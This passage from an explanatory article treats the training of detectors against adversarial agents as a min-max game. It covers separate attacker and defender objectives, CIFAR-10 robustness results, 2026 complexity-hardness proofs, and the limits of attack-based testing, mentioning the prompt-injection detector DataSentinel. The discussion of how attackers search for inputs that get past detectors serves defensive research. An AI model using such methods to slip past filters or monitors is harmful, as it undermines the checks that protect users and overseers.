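The example also needs at least three classes. If a detector only flags or passes messages, the change that maximizes cross-entropy also maximizes the probability of the wrong answer. This flaw therefore doesn't affect the attack used to train such a detector, though it does affect the attack used to train one that sorts traffic into several types. Even with two classes, a lower average surrogate loss can go with more errors, because one badly misclassified message can add more loss than several narrowly misclassified ones.

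The repair gives each side its own objective. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the change that most increases that class's score relative to the correct one, then uses whichever change did best. An attack succeeds if it puts a wrong class ahead, so an exact search will find a successful attack whenever one exists. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but on the altered images. With ten classes, the attacker must run nine searches per image instead of one.

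The table compares this method with the usual one on CIFAR-10, using the same type of network and ten steps per search. Each figure is the percentage of images labelled correctly. "Best" is the version of the network that scored highest on separate validation images during training, and "last" is the version at the end of training.

| Training | Unaltered images, best | Simple attack, best | Simple attack, last | APGD attack, best | APGD attack, last |
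|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual minimax | 83.7 | 46.7 | 39.9 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| Separate objectives | 85.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |

The best versions from the two methods are about equally robust, but the new method hardly declines by the end of training, whereas the usual one loses between 2 and 7 points. The size of that decline is uncertain, because APGD is meant to be the stronger attack but did less damage to the last version than the simple attack did. The new search was more clearly useful for testing. On nine leading networks, it came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, although AutoAttack used more steps and several restarts.

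Robey and colleagues blame the surrogate for the decline. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, attribute it to the smaller steps that training usually switches to partway through. They argue that this switch lets the network memorise the attacks on its training images without becoming more robust on new ones. In their experiments, the decline began whenever they reduced the step size and didn't occur when they kept it constant. A smaller reduction or a stronger simulated attacker also limited the decline. These changes kept the same surrogate, so the surrogate alone can't explain the decline, though it may contribute.

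### Hardness results from 2026

These failures may occur because the problem itself is hard, and not only because researchers haven't found the right algorithm. Several results from 2026 show that for general losses no efficient algorithm exists, or that one is very unlikely to exist.

They concern a modest goal, which is to find an approximate stationary point. At such a point, neither side can improve its result at more than a small rate ε by moving towards any other permitted choice. In ordinary minimisation this is fairly easy to find, because each step downhill lowers the loss and the loss can't fall forever. The number of steps needed is at most proportional to 1/ε².

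One player's progress can undo the other's. Let the loss be x times y, where the detector picks x to lower it and the agent picks y to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players start elsewhere and repeatedly take small steps at the same time, they circle the solution and drift away from it. With steps of 0.1 times the slope, their distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. Better methods solve this example easily because the loss is convex-concave, but it shows why the argument for minimisation fails with two players.

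Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard when the loss is neither convex for the detector nor concave for the agent. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The standard example is an enormous network in which each point has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out. Given one point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path from the known point has to stop somewhere. A short program can compute the neighbours of any point, but the path may be far too long to follow.

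A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for this puzzle and every other problem in the class, including finding Nash equilibria of general two-player games. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists, though this is unproven. A 2021 paper had already shown PPAD-hardness for contests in which one side's choice restricts what the other may choose. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's result covers the more natural case where the two sides' constraints are separate, as they normally are for a detector's weights and an agent's changes.

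In May, Bernasconi and colleagues proved a lower bound that doesn't rest on any such belief. It applies to algorithms that use only the loss's value and slope at chosen points, as gradient-based training does. In the worst case, the number of evaluations such an algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even if it can do unlimited computation between evaluations.

The problem is hard even without the losses used in these proofs, which could seem contrived. In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that it remains PPAD-hard when the loss is a sum of products of at most two variables and each variable appears in at most three products. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, independently found that quadratic losses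 are hard and extended the result to contests between teams. A contest of one player against one is easy to solve, but two against two is as hard as a general game if teammates can't coordinate their random choices. A company that runs two filters can avoid this on its own side by making one joint random draw for both, but two companies that each filter the same mail may not be able to.

The problem can be hard even when each side has only one parameter. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved in October that any deterministic algorithm for this case needs, in the worst case, a number of questions at least proportional to 1/√ε. They also proved the problem hard for CLS, a class inside PPAD that likewise has no known fast method. But making ε 100 times smaller multiplies the minimum number of questions by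 only ten, so the bound doesn't rule out reaching moderate accuracy quickly.

### What this means for a particular detector

A worst-case result shows that some losses are too hard for any efficient algorithm, but the loss of a given spam filter may not be one of them. The hard losses encode a logical puzzle in their slopes, while a loss that comes from real mail may have helpful structure, as the losses of linear filters often do. Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that computational hardness is a more fundamental reason for the well-known trouble with training generators against discriminators. They may be right, but nobody has shown that those training runs resemble the hard cases. The proofs also require an accuracy that becomes finer as the problem grows. A fixed accuracy might be all a defender needs, and Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard that is to reach in team games.

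The defender ultimately wants a low worst-case loss, which a stationary point doesn't guarantee. Small changes to the detector's weights don't help there, but a large change might. A detector far from any stationary point might still be good enough.

A defender can often judge a rule without solving the game. Suppose the website's defender guesses that flagging 40% of fast visitors is about right. The agent's best reply is to go fast, so the loss is at most 4 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.8. Suppose the defender also guesses a mixture for the agent, half medium and half fast. The best rule against that mixture loses 2, so no rule can guarantee a loss below 2. The 40% rule is therefore within 0.8 of the best possible guarantee, and better guesses would narrow the gap.

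With a neural network, finding the agent's best reply is itself hard. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but a search that finds no attack is only weak evidence that the loss is low, since a better search might find one. DataSentinel, whose simulated attacker searched over only one connecting string during training, has test results of this kind but no proven limit on its loss. To get a guarantee, the defender needs a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, such as the one that randomised smoothing provides for small changes to an image. Such a bound holds even if training never came near an equilibrium.
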